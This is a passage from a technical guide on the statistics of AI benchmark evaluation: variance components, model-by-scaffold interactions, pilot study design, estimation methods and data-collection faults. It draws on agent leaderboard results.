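Items can also be treated as fixed or sampled, and this choice underlies NIST's distinction between two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on a benchmark's exact items, and generalized accuracy is accuracy on the wider population of similar items (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026).

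Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can come from the same data and have nearly the same value, but their errors differ. The error in benchmark accuracy comes only from run-to-run noise, so repeating the same items enough times can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The error in generalized accuracy also depends on which items happened to be in the benchmark, and repeating them doesn't reduce that part.

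In Miller's example, two thirds of the variance of a score comes from run-to-run noise. With 198 items and one run of each, the standard error is 2.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.6 for generalized accuracy. With ten runs of each item, the standard errors fall to 0.9 and 2.2. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST points out.

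Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks and recommend a statistical model that estimates the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one benchmark, the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Whether the claim extends to new items therefore matters more for the table questions.

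Neither kind of accuracy extends to new conditions. Generalized accuracy extends the claim to similar questions, but only under the same prompt template, answer format and other settings. An evaluator has to decide separately whether to treat the items as fixed and whether to treat the conditions as fixed, and all four combinations are possible. For example, a hospital might want to automate exactly 100 standard forms without having decided on a scaffold, so only its items are fixed. In the running example, a comparison under one scaffold would then have an error variance of V_mc + V_e/100 = 19. Fixing the items removes V_mi, but the 9 from the interaction between model and condition remains.

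### The case for one standard condition

A leaderboard can remove variation in conditions by fixing one scaffold, one prompt and one judge for every model. A longer benchmark will then make the ranking as precise as anyone wants, but only for those conditions.

Standardising has real advantages. Every model faces the same test, so main effects cancel, and no company can choose a scaffold that flatters its own model. The leaderboard has to set up and maintain only one scaffold, and other people can repeat the test. Zhang and colleagues accept a locked harness as one of two valid ways to compare models, the other being a grid of models and harnesses. For scoring, the International Network goes further and recommends the same criteria, rubrics and graders in every comparison. (A shared judge may still favour some models' answers, so conclusions can depend on which judges the evaluator chose.)

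However, standardising removes the interaction only from claims about the standard condition. Each model's score still includes its hidden advantage or disadvantage under that scaffold. Suppose two organisations choose different standard scaffolds at random and run unlimited items. In the running example, the correlation between their scores would be V_m/(V_m + V_mc) = 36/45, or 0.80. What Hardy and colleagues call inter-scaffold reliability approaches this value as the number of items grows. If the effects follow a bell curve, the two organisations would rank about one in five pairs of models in opposite orders, and each would report its own order with near certainty.

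The grid from Zhang and colleagues illustrates the problem, though its differences are too small to prove it. A committee would have ranked GPT-5.4 first with the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 first with the improved harness, and GLM-5.1 first with the full harness. The leads were between 0.5 and 2.5 points.

A further objection is that developers build some models to work with particular scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified in a public scaffold and 72% to 75% in one from its own developer, xAI. With only one model, these figures can't show whether the gain came from a better scaffold or a better fit with the model, or how much each contributed. But if much of the gain came from fit, a leaderboard built on the public scaffold would underrate Grok 4 for people who use xAI's. The International Network makes the same point about prompts, arguing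 that testing a model with an unsuitable prompt reveals little about what it could do with a suitable one.

An evaluator could instead let every model use its best scaffold and prompt. The comparison is then between systems, and the results reflect the effort that went into tuning as well as the models. The International Network warns evaluators to tune on different items from those used for the final score. Otherwise they will select settings that scored well on those items by chance.

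Standardising is therefore a good choice when the claim is limited to a named condition. A team whose users all work in one scaffold can test a new model version in that scaffold alone. A leaderboard meant to show which model is better in general needs results from more than one condition, or at least an estimate of V_mc from another source.

### When the lowest score matters

A model's average performance across conditions, the measure used so far, is the wrong summary for some claims. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests under nine prompt wordings and 60% under a tenth. It averages 95.1%, slightly better than a model that refuses 94% under all ten. But anyone trying to misuse the first model will look for the tenth wording, so the second model is far safer against them. The International Network accordingly recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics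 for risk assessment.

An evaluator making a worst-case claim is looking for the conditions that lower the score, so V_c and V_mc are no longer errors to average away. This affects how the test is designed.

Noise biases the lowest score downward. If a scaffold makes no real difference to a model, its scores under four scaffolds will still differ by chance, and the evaluator will report the lowest. More items do help here. In the running example, the reported score would be about 3 points too low on average with 100 items, and 0.8 points with 1,600. The evaluator can also rerun the worst condition on fresh items and report the new score.

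Untested conditions create the opposite error, which more items cannot reduce. The lowest score among the tested conditions cannot be lower than the lowest among all conditions. In the example, the effects of conditions on one model's true score have a standard deviation of 5 points. If these effects follow a bell curve, the lowest of four true scores will be about 5 points below the model's average, and the lowest of twenty about 9 points below. A model tested under fewer conditions will therefore tend to look safer. Worst-case comparisons need the same conditions for every model. Even then, a random sample of conditions may make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker does not choose prompts at random.

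The table below lists the components that count as error for each kind of claim. The last column gives the error variance that would remain in the running example after unlimited items, with one scaffold tested unless otherwise stated in the claim.

| Claim | Components that count as error | Left after unlimited items |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B on average across scaffolds | V_mi, V_mc, V_e | 9 |
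| Model A averages above 60% across scaffolds | V_i, V_mi, V_c, V_mc, V_ic, V_e | 25 |
| Model A is better than model B under scaffold 1 | V_mi, V_e | 0 |
| Model A is better than model B on average over a closed list of scaffolds, all tested | V_mi, V_e | 0 |
| Model A is better than model B on exactly these items, across scaffolds | V_mc, V_e | 9 |
| System X is better than system Y, which has a different model and scaffold | V_mi, V_ic, V_e | 0 |
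| System X scores above 60% | V_i, V_mi, V_ic, V_e | 0 |
| Model A scores above 60% under every scaffold on a closed list, all tested | V_i, V_mi, V_ic, V_e | 0 |

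## Running a pilot that can detect the interaction

Any claim meant to hold across scaffolds, judges or prompts has V_mc in its error. V_mc depends on the models, the conditions and the benchmark, so an evaluator can't look it up and has to estimate it from a pilot study (called a G-study in the literature), in which several models answer the same items under several conditions. The pilot can be much smaller than the full evaluation. Messing found that a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations about where to put effort as a run eight times its size.

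The evaluator first chooses testing conditions that do not change the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. The evaluator then runs every model on every item under every condition, repeats some of the runs, estimates the variance components and checks the data for faults.

### Choosing conditions and models

A pilot can only measure how much models' relative scores change across the conditions it includes. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, Kishore (2026) warns that a prompt paraphrase that adds a criterion to the rubric is a different test and inflates the error, while nearly identical paraphrases hide that error. Kishore advises fixing the rubric first, writing six to ten paraphrases, and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before collecting any data.

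Messing requires all prompt variants to share the task or rubric, the benchmark content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode. Kishore differs only in letting the output format vary. Messing's rule is safer when a program scores the benchmark, because a prompt that changes the form of the answer can also change how often the program finds the answer. An evaluator who wants to study answer formats can treat format as a separate condition and test each wording with each format.

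If one scaffold can search the web and another can't, a knowledge test becomes a search test under the first. The evaluator should decide which tools and limits belong to the task and keep them the same in every scaffold. The scaffolds can then differ in how they report errors, retry commands or shorten the history.

For judges, the pilot should include only models that the evaluator would accept in the real evaluation. Anand included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one in a panel of nine to observe their results, but based the main conclusions on six current judges. The panel also included the same judge twice, through two hosts. The two copies differed so little that counting them as separate conditions would make V_mc look too small.

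The models in the pilot should resemble the ones the evaluator wants to compare. The evaluator should also choose the models and conditions before seeing how they interact, because a pair of scaffolds picked for reversing a ranking will make V_mc look too large.

### What a design can separate

According to Hardy and colleagues, a design can separate two sources of variance only if its data contain pairs of marks that share one source but not the other.

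Two marks from the same model under different scaffolds share the model effect but not the model-by-condition effect. A pilot with only one scaffold has no such pairs, so it can't separate V_mc from V_m. Repeating the same test doesn't separate them either. In Kishore's simulated data, five runs with the same prompt and judge had an agreement coefficient of at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single rating across prompts and judges was only 0.74.

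The evaluator needs at least two runs of the same model on the same item under the same condition to separate the two parts of V_e, lasting peculiarities and run-to-run noise. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an evaluator with only one right-or-wrong mark can't tell a peculiar strength from a lucky guess.

The evaluator can usually leave the two parts merged, because adding items reduces both. The evaluator needs to separate them to decide whether repeated runs are worthwhile, or to calculate the error for a claim about exactly these items and conditions.

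Repeating a sample of the runs is enough to estimate run-to-run variance, which is half the average squared difference between two runs. With marks of 0 and 100, if two runs disagree 14% of the time, the variance is 0.5 × 0.14 × 10,000 = 700. A thousand repeated pairs would estimate this with a standard error of about 55. In the running example, the 700 would leave 300 of V_e's 1,000 for the lasting peculiarities. Three runs of everything would then reduce V_e to 300 + 700/3, or 533, and no number of runs could reduce it below 300.

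The pilot should also use the same items in every cell of the model-by-condition table. A model that suits those items then gains equally under every condition, so its advantage can't be mistaken for an interaction. With 200 shared items, chance contributes V_e/200 = 5 to the variance of each cell's interaction. If every cell had its own 200 items, it would contribute 11, because V_i, V_mi and V_ic would add to the variance too.

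### The simplest estimator

The simplest estimator needs only the average score of each model under each condition. Calculate each cell's interaction as in the invented table for models A and B, by subtracting the row and column averages and adding the overall average. Square these values and add them up to get S. With n_m models,

estimated V_mc = S / ((n_m − 1)(n_c − 1)) − V_e / n_i

The divisor is the degrees of freedom, which is the number of interaction values that can vary independently. These values add up to zero in each row and each column, so in a 2-by-2 table one value determines the other three. The last term removes the part of S that chance would produce even if there were no interaction.

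The evaluator can estimate V_e from the same data by doing the subtraction for each item separately and measuring how much the results vary from item to item. This is particularly easy with two models and two conditions. For each item, calculate

D = (A under 1) − (A under 2) − (B under 1) + (B under 2)

The variance of D across items, divided by 4, is the estimate of V_e.

Suppose the invented table, with scores of 70 and 60 for A and 64 and 66 for B, came from 200 items. Each interaction value is 3 or −3, so S is 36, with one degree of freedom. If V_e is 1,000, the estimate of V_mc is 36 − 1,000/200 = 31.

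The table gives good evidence that an interaction exists. The average of D is 70 − 60 − 64 + 66 = 12, with a standard error of 4.5, and chance alone would produce a value that far from zero less than 1% of the time. But it gives almost no information about how large interactions typically are, so the estimate of 31 is nearly useless for planning. If the interaction effects follow a bell curve, the 95% range for their standard deviation runs from 1.5 to 191 points, and the upper end is impossible on a percentage scale.

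### How large the pilot should be

The table below compares pilots of different sizes. The range is for the standard deviation of the interaction effects, as a multiple of the estimate, and assumes enough items to make the noise term negligible. The last two columns use the running example, with 200 items and a true V_mc of 9. Detection means a significant result at the 5% level.

| Models × conditions | Degrees of freedom | 95% range | Chance of detecting the interaction | Chance of a negative estimate |
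|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1 | 0.45 to 32 | 24% | 45% |
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 49% | 16% |
| 6 × 5 | 20 | 0.77 to 1.44 | 94% | 0.4% |
| 10 × 10 | 81 | 0.87 to 1.18 | Over 99% | Almost none |

Six models and five conditions are a reasonable target. With 200 items, that takes 6,000 runs, plus any repeats. If the variance estimate came out at exactly 9, the 95% range for the standard deviation would be 1.8 to 4.9 points, which is somewhat wider than in the table because the noise isn't negligible.

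Adding items narrows this range only a little. With 1,000 items, the pilot would need 30,000 runs and the range would be 2.2 to 4.5 points. A pilot with ten models, ten conditions and 200 items would need only 20,000 runs, and the range would be 2.4 to 3.8 points. So once a pilot has a few hundred items, it is better to add models and conditions than more items, if the evaluator can find enough of them.

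These calculations assume that one condition is as likely as another to suit particular models. If most scaffolds are alike and a few are odd, a pilot with two scaffolds can easily miss the odd ones, even with twenty models and 19 degrees of freedom.

The same pilot gives a much poorer estimate of V_c, which matters for claims about the level of a score. Five conditions provide only four degrees of freedom for V_c, however many models take the test. Kishore's simulation shows this contrast. It had 120 learners' responses, which correspond to the models in a benchmark, and three language models as judges. The 95% interval was 0.126 to 0.191 for the response-by-judge variance and 0.020 to 4.136 for the variance in the judges' overall severity.

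### Choosing an estimation method

The calculation above is a form of analysis of variance (ANOVA). It is fast, easy to check by hand, and requires no assumption about the shape of the effects, although the ranges in the table require one. However, it needs a complete table, and in small pilots it often gives a negative estimate for a variance, which can't be below zero.

A negative estimate means the interactions in the table were smaller than chance would usually produce. Anand reports negative estimates as zero when listing the components, but keeps them negative when calculating the error. Replacing them with zero would make the calculated error too large on average. An evaluator who needs one cautious figure for planning can use the upper end of the range for V_mc. In a pilot with six models, five conditions and 200 items, an estimate of zero is still compatible with a V_mc of 5.4.

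Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) looks for the variances that make the observed data most probable, after allowing for the fact that the overall average is also an estimate. Messing and Kishore both use it through lme4, a package for the statistical language R. For a pilot with one run per cell, the model is

`score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|item) + (1|condition) + (1|model:item) + (1|model:condition) + (1|item:condition)`

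The term `model:condition` gives V_mc and the residual gives V_e. If every cell has repeated runs, adding `(1|model:item:condition)` separates the two parts of V_e.

When the table is complete and no estimate is negative, REML and ANOVA give the same estimates. In Kishore's data they matched to three decimal places. REML can also handle gaps. Deleting 3% of Kishore's ratings at random changed no variance component by more than 0.001, but real gaps are rarely random. If a scaffold hangs when a model sets no time limit, the missing runs are mostly that model's failures, and leaving them out hides an interaction.

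REML does not return negative variances. It usually reports zero instead, which is easy to misread as proof that there is no interaction. Testing whether a variance is zero also needs a correction, because a variance can't be negative. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the usual chi-squared reference distribution is wrong here. For a single variance, the standard p-value is about twice as large as it should be.

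Bayesian logistic models are better suited to sparse leaderboards and right-or-wrong marks. They treat the log-odds of success as a sum of effects for the model, item, scaffold and their interactions. The analyst gives the standard deviation of each type of effect a prior, which is a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. The fitted model then gives a range of plausible values for each component, and the analyst can include that uncertainty in the estimates of reliability and error.

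*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework and software for this kind of analysis, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. It relies on partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a group with few data toward the average of similar groups. Luettgau and colleagues describe it as stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where they consider t-tests unreliable. However, the analyst has to choose priors and check that the software has converged, which they consider the hardest part of using it.

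Priors matter a great deal when there are few scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues used their software's default prior, which puts half its weight on standard deviations above 1.9 in log-odds. They estimated a standard deviation of 0.36 for the model-by-scaffold interaction from nine benchmarks combined. With only two or three scaffolds, this prior could pull the estimate well above what the data support. An evaluator should repeat the analysis with a narrower prior to see whether the conclusion changes.

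For a complete pilot with scores in the middle of the range, ANOVA or REML is enough. Hardy and colleagues suggest comparing several methods when the data are sparse. If the methods give different answers about which components are largest, there isn't yet enough benchmark data to tell.

### Gaps in the table

Public leaderboards seldom include results for every model under every scaffold. Suppose models A and B ran only under scaffold 1, while C and D ran only under scaffold 2. In this disconnected design, every score would be the same if scaffold 1 were 5 points easier and A and B were both 5 points weaker. The data therefore can't show whether A is better than C.

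Running one of the models under both scaffolds would connect the two groups. Hardy and colleagues show that data from a connected network of tested combinations can separate average differences between models from average differences between scaffolds, provided models and scaffolds do not interact. A Bayesian program will return estimates even for a disconnected design, but comparisons between the groups then depend on the prior.

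Estimating V_mc requires more than a connected network. For a connected table with gaps, the degrees of freedom for the interaction are

tested combinations − models − conditions + 1

For a complete 2-by-2 table, the count is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, as before. If model B never ran under scaffold 2, the network would still be connected, but the count would be 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0.

The degrees of freedom vary widely across benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public leaderboard from Princeton University that supplied most of the data for Hardy and colleagues. CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers, had 34 models, three scaffolds and 56 combinations, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom. SWE-bench Verified Mini had 24 models, two scaffolds and 26 combinations, which leaves one. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, had 13 models, two scaffolds and 14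 combinations, so only one model ran under both scaffolds and there were no degrees of freedom. Any estimate of V_mc for USACO alone must therefore come almost entirely from the prior and other assumptions.

Pooling the nine benchmarks helps because some models and scaffolds appear on several of them. But even with almost 30,000 runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the model-by-scaffold interaction was wide, from 0.05 to 0.61 in log-odds. Testing a few missing model-scaffold combinations, using models that already appear elsewhere, would probably have narrowed the interval more than thousands of extra runs of existing combinations.

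### Percentage points or log-odds

Suppose switching scaffolds raises one model's success rate from 50% to 70% and another's from 90% to 95.5%. In percentage points, the first gain is almost four times the second, so there is an interaction. But the odds of success rise from 1 to 2.33 for the first model and from 9 to 21 for the second. Both increase by a factor of 2.33, so the gains in log-odds are equal and the interaction on that scale is zero.

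The reverse can happen too. If one model rises from 50% to 60% and another from 85% to 95%, both gain 10 points, but their log-odds rise by 0.41 and 1.21 respectively.

Some interactions don't depend on the scale. In the invented table, A beats B under scaffold 1 and B beats A under scaffold 2, and no scale that preserves the order of scores can remove that reversal. When only the size of the gap changes, the evaluator has to choose a scale that fits the claim. Percentage points suit a leaderboard that reports percentages and a detectable difference stated in points. Log-odds are better for models near 0% or 100%, or for applying an estimate to a harder or easier benchmark.

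Converting between log-odds and points requires the model's average score. If all items are equally hard, an interaction of 0.12 in log-odds is about 3 points (V_mc = 9) for a model that averages 50%, but only 1.1 points (V_mc = 1.2) for one that averages 90%. Real items vary in difficulty, so it is better to simulate scores from the fitted statistical model and calculate the interaction from those.

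Shares of variance can change greatly with the scale. On SciCode, a set of research coding problems where every model scored below 10%, Hardy and colleagues attributed 23.5% of the variance to items with a linear model and 76.6% with a logistic one. The linear model's residual is estimated from the data and includes the randomness of right-or-wrong marks, while the logistic model's residual is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.3 squared log-odds. A reliability of 0.8 on one scale is therefore not comparable to 0.8 on the other, and variance components from the two scales can't be combined.

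### Checking for failures in the data

Faults in data collection can look like variance components, or hide them. In the main study, Anand ran each judgment three times to measure run-to-run noise, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the last character. The service that handled the requests was storing responses and returning the stored copies, which made the judges appear almost perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the fault because the logs recorded an identifier for every response. Before starting a pilot, an evaluator can send the same request several times and check that each response has a new identifier.

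Anand also lost a judge without any error message. The evaluator had allowed only enough tokens for a score, so some judges that reason before answering returned nothing. The lost judge was missing from the data but still part of the reported design. In a later comparison with longer prompts, another judge returned so many empty responses that Anand dropped it, along with 12 of the 50 items. Anand then recalculated both sides using only the models, items and judges they shared, to keep the comparison fair.

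Blank answers distort the estimate of V_mc more if the scoring program marks them wrong. Suppose that in a pilot with six models and five conditions, one model returns blanks on a fifth of the items under one condition, and its score there falls from 70 to 56. This would add about 6.5 on average to the estimate of V_mc, when the true value is 9. Evaluators can find such blanks by counting the usable responses in every cell. If the model would also fail in ordinary use of that scaffold, the failure is part of the interaction and the zeros should stay. If the evaluator's own token limit caused the blanks, the evaluator should raise the limit and repeat the runs.

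Messing found a similar fault in a prompt for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. One of five prompts omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so models wrote longer responses and the token limit cut many of them off. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of error variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because it didn't keep the answer format constant. The warning sign is a large difference between conditions in the share of responses that reach the token limit or contain no answer the program can find.

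Truncation does not always show up in the interaction. About 15% of the answers that Anand's judges scored had been cut off at the token limit. Every judge saw the same shortened answers, so a wordy model lost points with all of them. That loss counts toward V_m, and a pilot that varies only the judges cannot distinguish it from a real difference between models.

Model updates can also create a false interaction. Kishore warns that companies change their models without notice, and recommends keeping the raw outputs and recording version identifiers and dates. If an evaluator runs scaffold 1 in one week and scaffold 2 in the next, an update to one model between them will look like that model performs better with one scaffold. Mixing the order of the runs prevents this.

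To check the estimate itself, Messing recommends recalculating it without each judge in turn, which shows whether a single judge accounts for most of the variance. The same check works for scaffolds and prompts. A second check is to include comparisons where the true difference is zero. For twelve systems, Anand generated two extra sets of answers with identical settings and treated them as separate systems. The usual test found a difference in 2.5% of these pairs, below the intended 5%. A much higher rate would have shown that the calculation was leaving out some source of error.

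## How much scaffolds matter in agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variance components for agents from the public results of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their data contain 29,923 runs by 54 models under 13 scaffolds, on nine benchmarks that cover web browsing, programming, scientific computing and customer service. Each run is one attempt at one task that either succeeds or fails. Every benchmark has two or three scaffolds. Eight of the nine share a general-purpose scaffold called HAL Generalist, and most of the other scaffolds are specific to one benchmark.

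### Ranking models and ranking systems

For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian logistic model with effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these, and with V_e fixed at 3.3 (in squared log-odds). The reliabilities below were calculated with the error formulas for models and for systems, and are medians of the plausible values from this fit. The degrees of freedom are those for the model-by-scaffold interaction.

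| Benchmark | Tasks | Degrees of freedom | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 20 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 65 | 18 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 5 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 17 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 1 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 307 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
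| GAIA | 165 | 12 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 11 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 9 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. Their reliability for ranking models is lower, at 0.148 to 0.841, and adding tasks would hardly help. The largest gain from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on tau-bench Airline, where agents handle customers' flight bookings. On Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

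Each benchmark has two or three scaffolds, but the figures for models describe a ranking under just one. The published variance components reproduce those figures only if the number of scaffolds, n_c, is set to 1. Averaging over two scaffolds would raise the reliability ceiling from 0.153 to about 0.27 on Online-Mind2Web, and from 0.552 to about 0.71 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The same components imply that running the existing tasks under a second scaffold would improve reliability more than running unlimited tasks under one scaffold on all nine benchmarks.

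Hardy and colleagues also measured how well two scaffolds agree about the models. Their inter-scaffold reliability is the expected correlation between models' scores under two randomly drawn scaffolds that use the same tasks:

(V_m + V_mi/n_i) / (V_m + V_mi/n_i + V_mc + V_e/n_i)

The numerator includes the model-by-item term because a model that happens to suit the chosen tasks scores higher under both scaffolds. In the running example, the ratio is 0.69 with 100 items and 0.79 with 1,600.

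The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. If the effects are normally distributed, about 55% of model pairs would rank in the same order under two scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and about 82% would on CORE-Bench Hard.

Agreement on Online-Mind2Web is low mainly because the 13 models have similar average ability, so a modest interaction between scaffold and model is enough to reorder them. Converting the published shares of variance to log-odds gives a spread between models of about 0.3 on Online-Mind2Web and 1.2 on CORE-Bench Hard. The interaction effects differ much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.45 on CORE-Bench Hard.

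Scaffolds also affect which tasks a system solves. In a joint analysis of all nine benchmarks, the task-by-scaffold effects had a standard deviation of 1.03, compared with 0.88 for the task-by-model effects, and the probability that the scaffold effects vary more is 84%. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same average score but succeed on different tasks. This matters to someone buying a system for a particular kind of work, but the task-by-scaffold effects cancel when comparing two models on the same scaffold.

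### What two or three scaffolds can establish

The 95% interval for the agreement of 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. At the lower end, a ranking under one scaffold would be useless for predicting the ranking under another. At the upper end, about 70% of pairs of models would keep their order. For CORE-Bench Hard, the interval is 0.631 to 0.947, or about 72% to 90% of pairs. The data support the claim that rankings agree more across scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, but the level of agreement on Online-Mind2Web remains very uncertain.

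The estimates for USACO and SWE-bench Verified Mini, which have at most one degree of freedom for the interaction, depend heavily on the prior. Their estimated interaction effects have standard deviations of roughly 2 in log-odds, the highest of the nine and close to the prior's median of 1.9. The software would probably have returned similar values with no data on the interaction.

Comparing estimation methods raises the same suspicion. Hardy and colleagues fitted a linear model and a non-Bayesian logistic model alongside the Bayesian one, and each fit gives a reliability ceiling, V_m / (V_m + V_mc), for each benchmark. The three ceilings lie between 0.33 and 0.35 for GAIA, a test of general assistants, and between 0.64 and 0.71 for tau-bench Airline. For USACO they are 1.0 (linear), 0.43 (Bayesian) and 0 (non-Bayesian logistic), which is too wide a spread to support a conclusion about scaffolds.

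The high reliabilities for systems are safer, even though they count differences between scaffolds as signal. On ScienceAgentBench, where agents write programs to analyse scientific data, the scaffold main effect makes up almost 90% of the signal for systems and is estimated from only two scaffolds. Even if that effect were zero, the reliability for systems would be about 0.92.

In the fit that pools all nine benchmarks, a model's scaffold effects have a general part, with a standard deviation of 0.36 in log-odds, and a part specific to each benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The combined standard deviation is about 0.66, or about 8 percentage points for models that solve half of their tasks, when tasks vary in difficulty as much as these do.

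By that estimate, the 3-point interaction in the running example is modest for an agent benchmark. With an interaction of 8 points, two models tested under one scaffold must differ by about 22 points for the difference to be significant, however many tasks they attempt. The estimate is rough, since the 95% intervals for the two parts are 0.05 to 0.61 and 0.24 to 0.79. It also describes changes between a general-purpose scaffold and a specialist one, and two versions of the same scaffold may interact with models much less.

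Hardy and colleagues checked the pooled result by leaving out parts of the data and refitting a non-Bayesian version of the statistical model. When they left out one AI model at a time, the share of total variance due to the general model-by-scaffold interaction stayed between 0.6% and 1.2%. When they left out one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time, it ranged more widely, from 0.3% to 1.2%, so the data are short of scaffolds rather than models.

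### Crossed experiments

In the leaderboard data, many models ran under only one scaffold. A crossed experiment runs every model under every scaffold, but a small one may be too noisy to show an interaction. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models under all four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, on the same 15 retail tasks. The table gives the number of tasks each model solved.

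| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The models' ranking changes with the scaffold. GPT-4o ties with Sonnet under Act but comes last under ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions. Changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points, or four tasks.

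These changes in order are not evidence of an interaction, however. The sum of the squared interaction values, divided by its six degrees of freedom, is about 21 squared percentage points. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran one cell twice, which gives an estimate of how much results vary by chance. In that cell, Sonnet under tool-calling solved 11 of 15 tasks the first time and 13 the second. Two changed results in 15 imply a run-to-run variance of about 670, which contributes 670/15, or about 44, to each cell. Run-to-run noise alone could therefore produce about twice the variation in the table, and the estimate of V_mc is negative. With so few tasks, a large interaction could also go undetected. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues accordingly present the table as a set of estimates and don't claim significance.

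The few-shot scaffold shows the model worked examples. Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports that the scaffold's airline version loads examples that overlap with the test tasks, and leaves that version out of its analysis. The same scaffold is one of the three in Hardy and colleagues' data for tau-bench Airline. If some models copy from the examples more than others do, part of the interaction between model and scaffold in those data comes from leaked answers.

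*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a larger experiment, does find an interaction between model and scaffold. It tested five models under three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was ReAct. Another was Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plays three roles in turn, dividing up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing progress. On the harder questions, switching from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater raised accuracy by the following amounts, excluding runs spoiled by a technical fault.

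| Model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 |

The gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 therefore differs by 26 points between the two scaffolds. The standard errors of such gains in this study were around 4 or 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the noise is similar to that in the running example, the five gains imply interaction effects with a standard deviation of 7 or 8 points, close to the estimate from the pooled leaderboard data. The 95% range for this standard deviation is wide, from about 4 to 22 points, because there are only four degrees of freedom.

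Starace's test rejected the hypothesis that the scaffolds have equal effects (p < 0.0001). That p-value is too small, because the test accounted for differences in difficulty between questions but not for a model's lasting strengths on particular questions. It therefore treated three attempts by one model at one question as nearly independent evidence. The scaffolds also came with different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while Planner-Actor-Rater had a search tool and a text editor, so the gains combine the effect of the loop with that of the tools.

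The three Claude models gained similar amounts, so much of the gain cancels when they are compared with each other. The gap between Opus and Haiku changed by 9 points, a third of the change in the gap between Opus and GPT-5.5. A single scaffold may therefore be good enough for comparing models from one developer but not models from different developers. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most, which does not support Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

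A scaffold can also hide differences between models without reversing them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues built ComtradeBench, in which an agent must collect records from an unreliable data service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the result. In the original scaffold, fixed code did all of these steps. On the task the researchers compared, seven models submitted identical data and all scored 1.0 for accuracy. When the researchers left the steps to the models, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and two scored 0. This large interaction has an obvious cause, and it violates the assumption that differences between models have the same variance under every scaffold.

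### Compute limits and hosting

Limits on tokens, steps and time can hide differences in a similar way. One ComtradeBench task required a model to write out 750 records in a single submission, which would take roughly 40,000 tokens at about 54 tokens per record. The researchers allowed 6,000 tokens for most models and 12,000 for those they classed as reasoning models. No model could score above 0.26 with the smaller limit or 0.46 with the larger. The six models tested scored between 0 and 0.13, and the researchers dropped the task from their main results.

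Models use different amounts of output to do the same work, so an intermediate limit will usually stop some models and not others. In the ComtradeBench case, the limit differed between models, so comparing the models also meant comparing different limits. An evaluator can measure how much a limit matters by running every model under two limits and estimating V_mc in the usual way.

Technical faults at the company hosting a model can create an interaction between model and scaffold. During Starace's experiment, 314 runs failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. The fault affected only Claude models, and mostly Opus and Sonnet under the two scaffolds other than ReAct. The gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions is 14 points if the failed runs count as wrong answers and 28 if they are left out.

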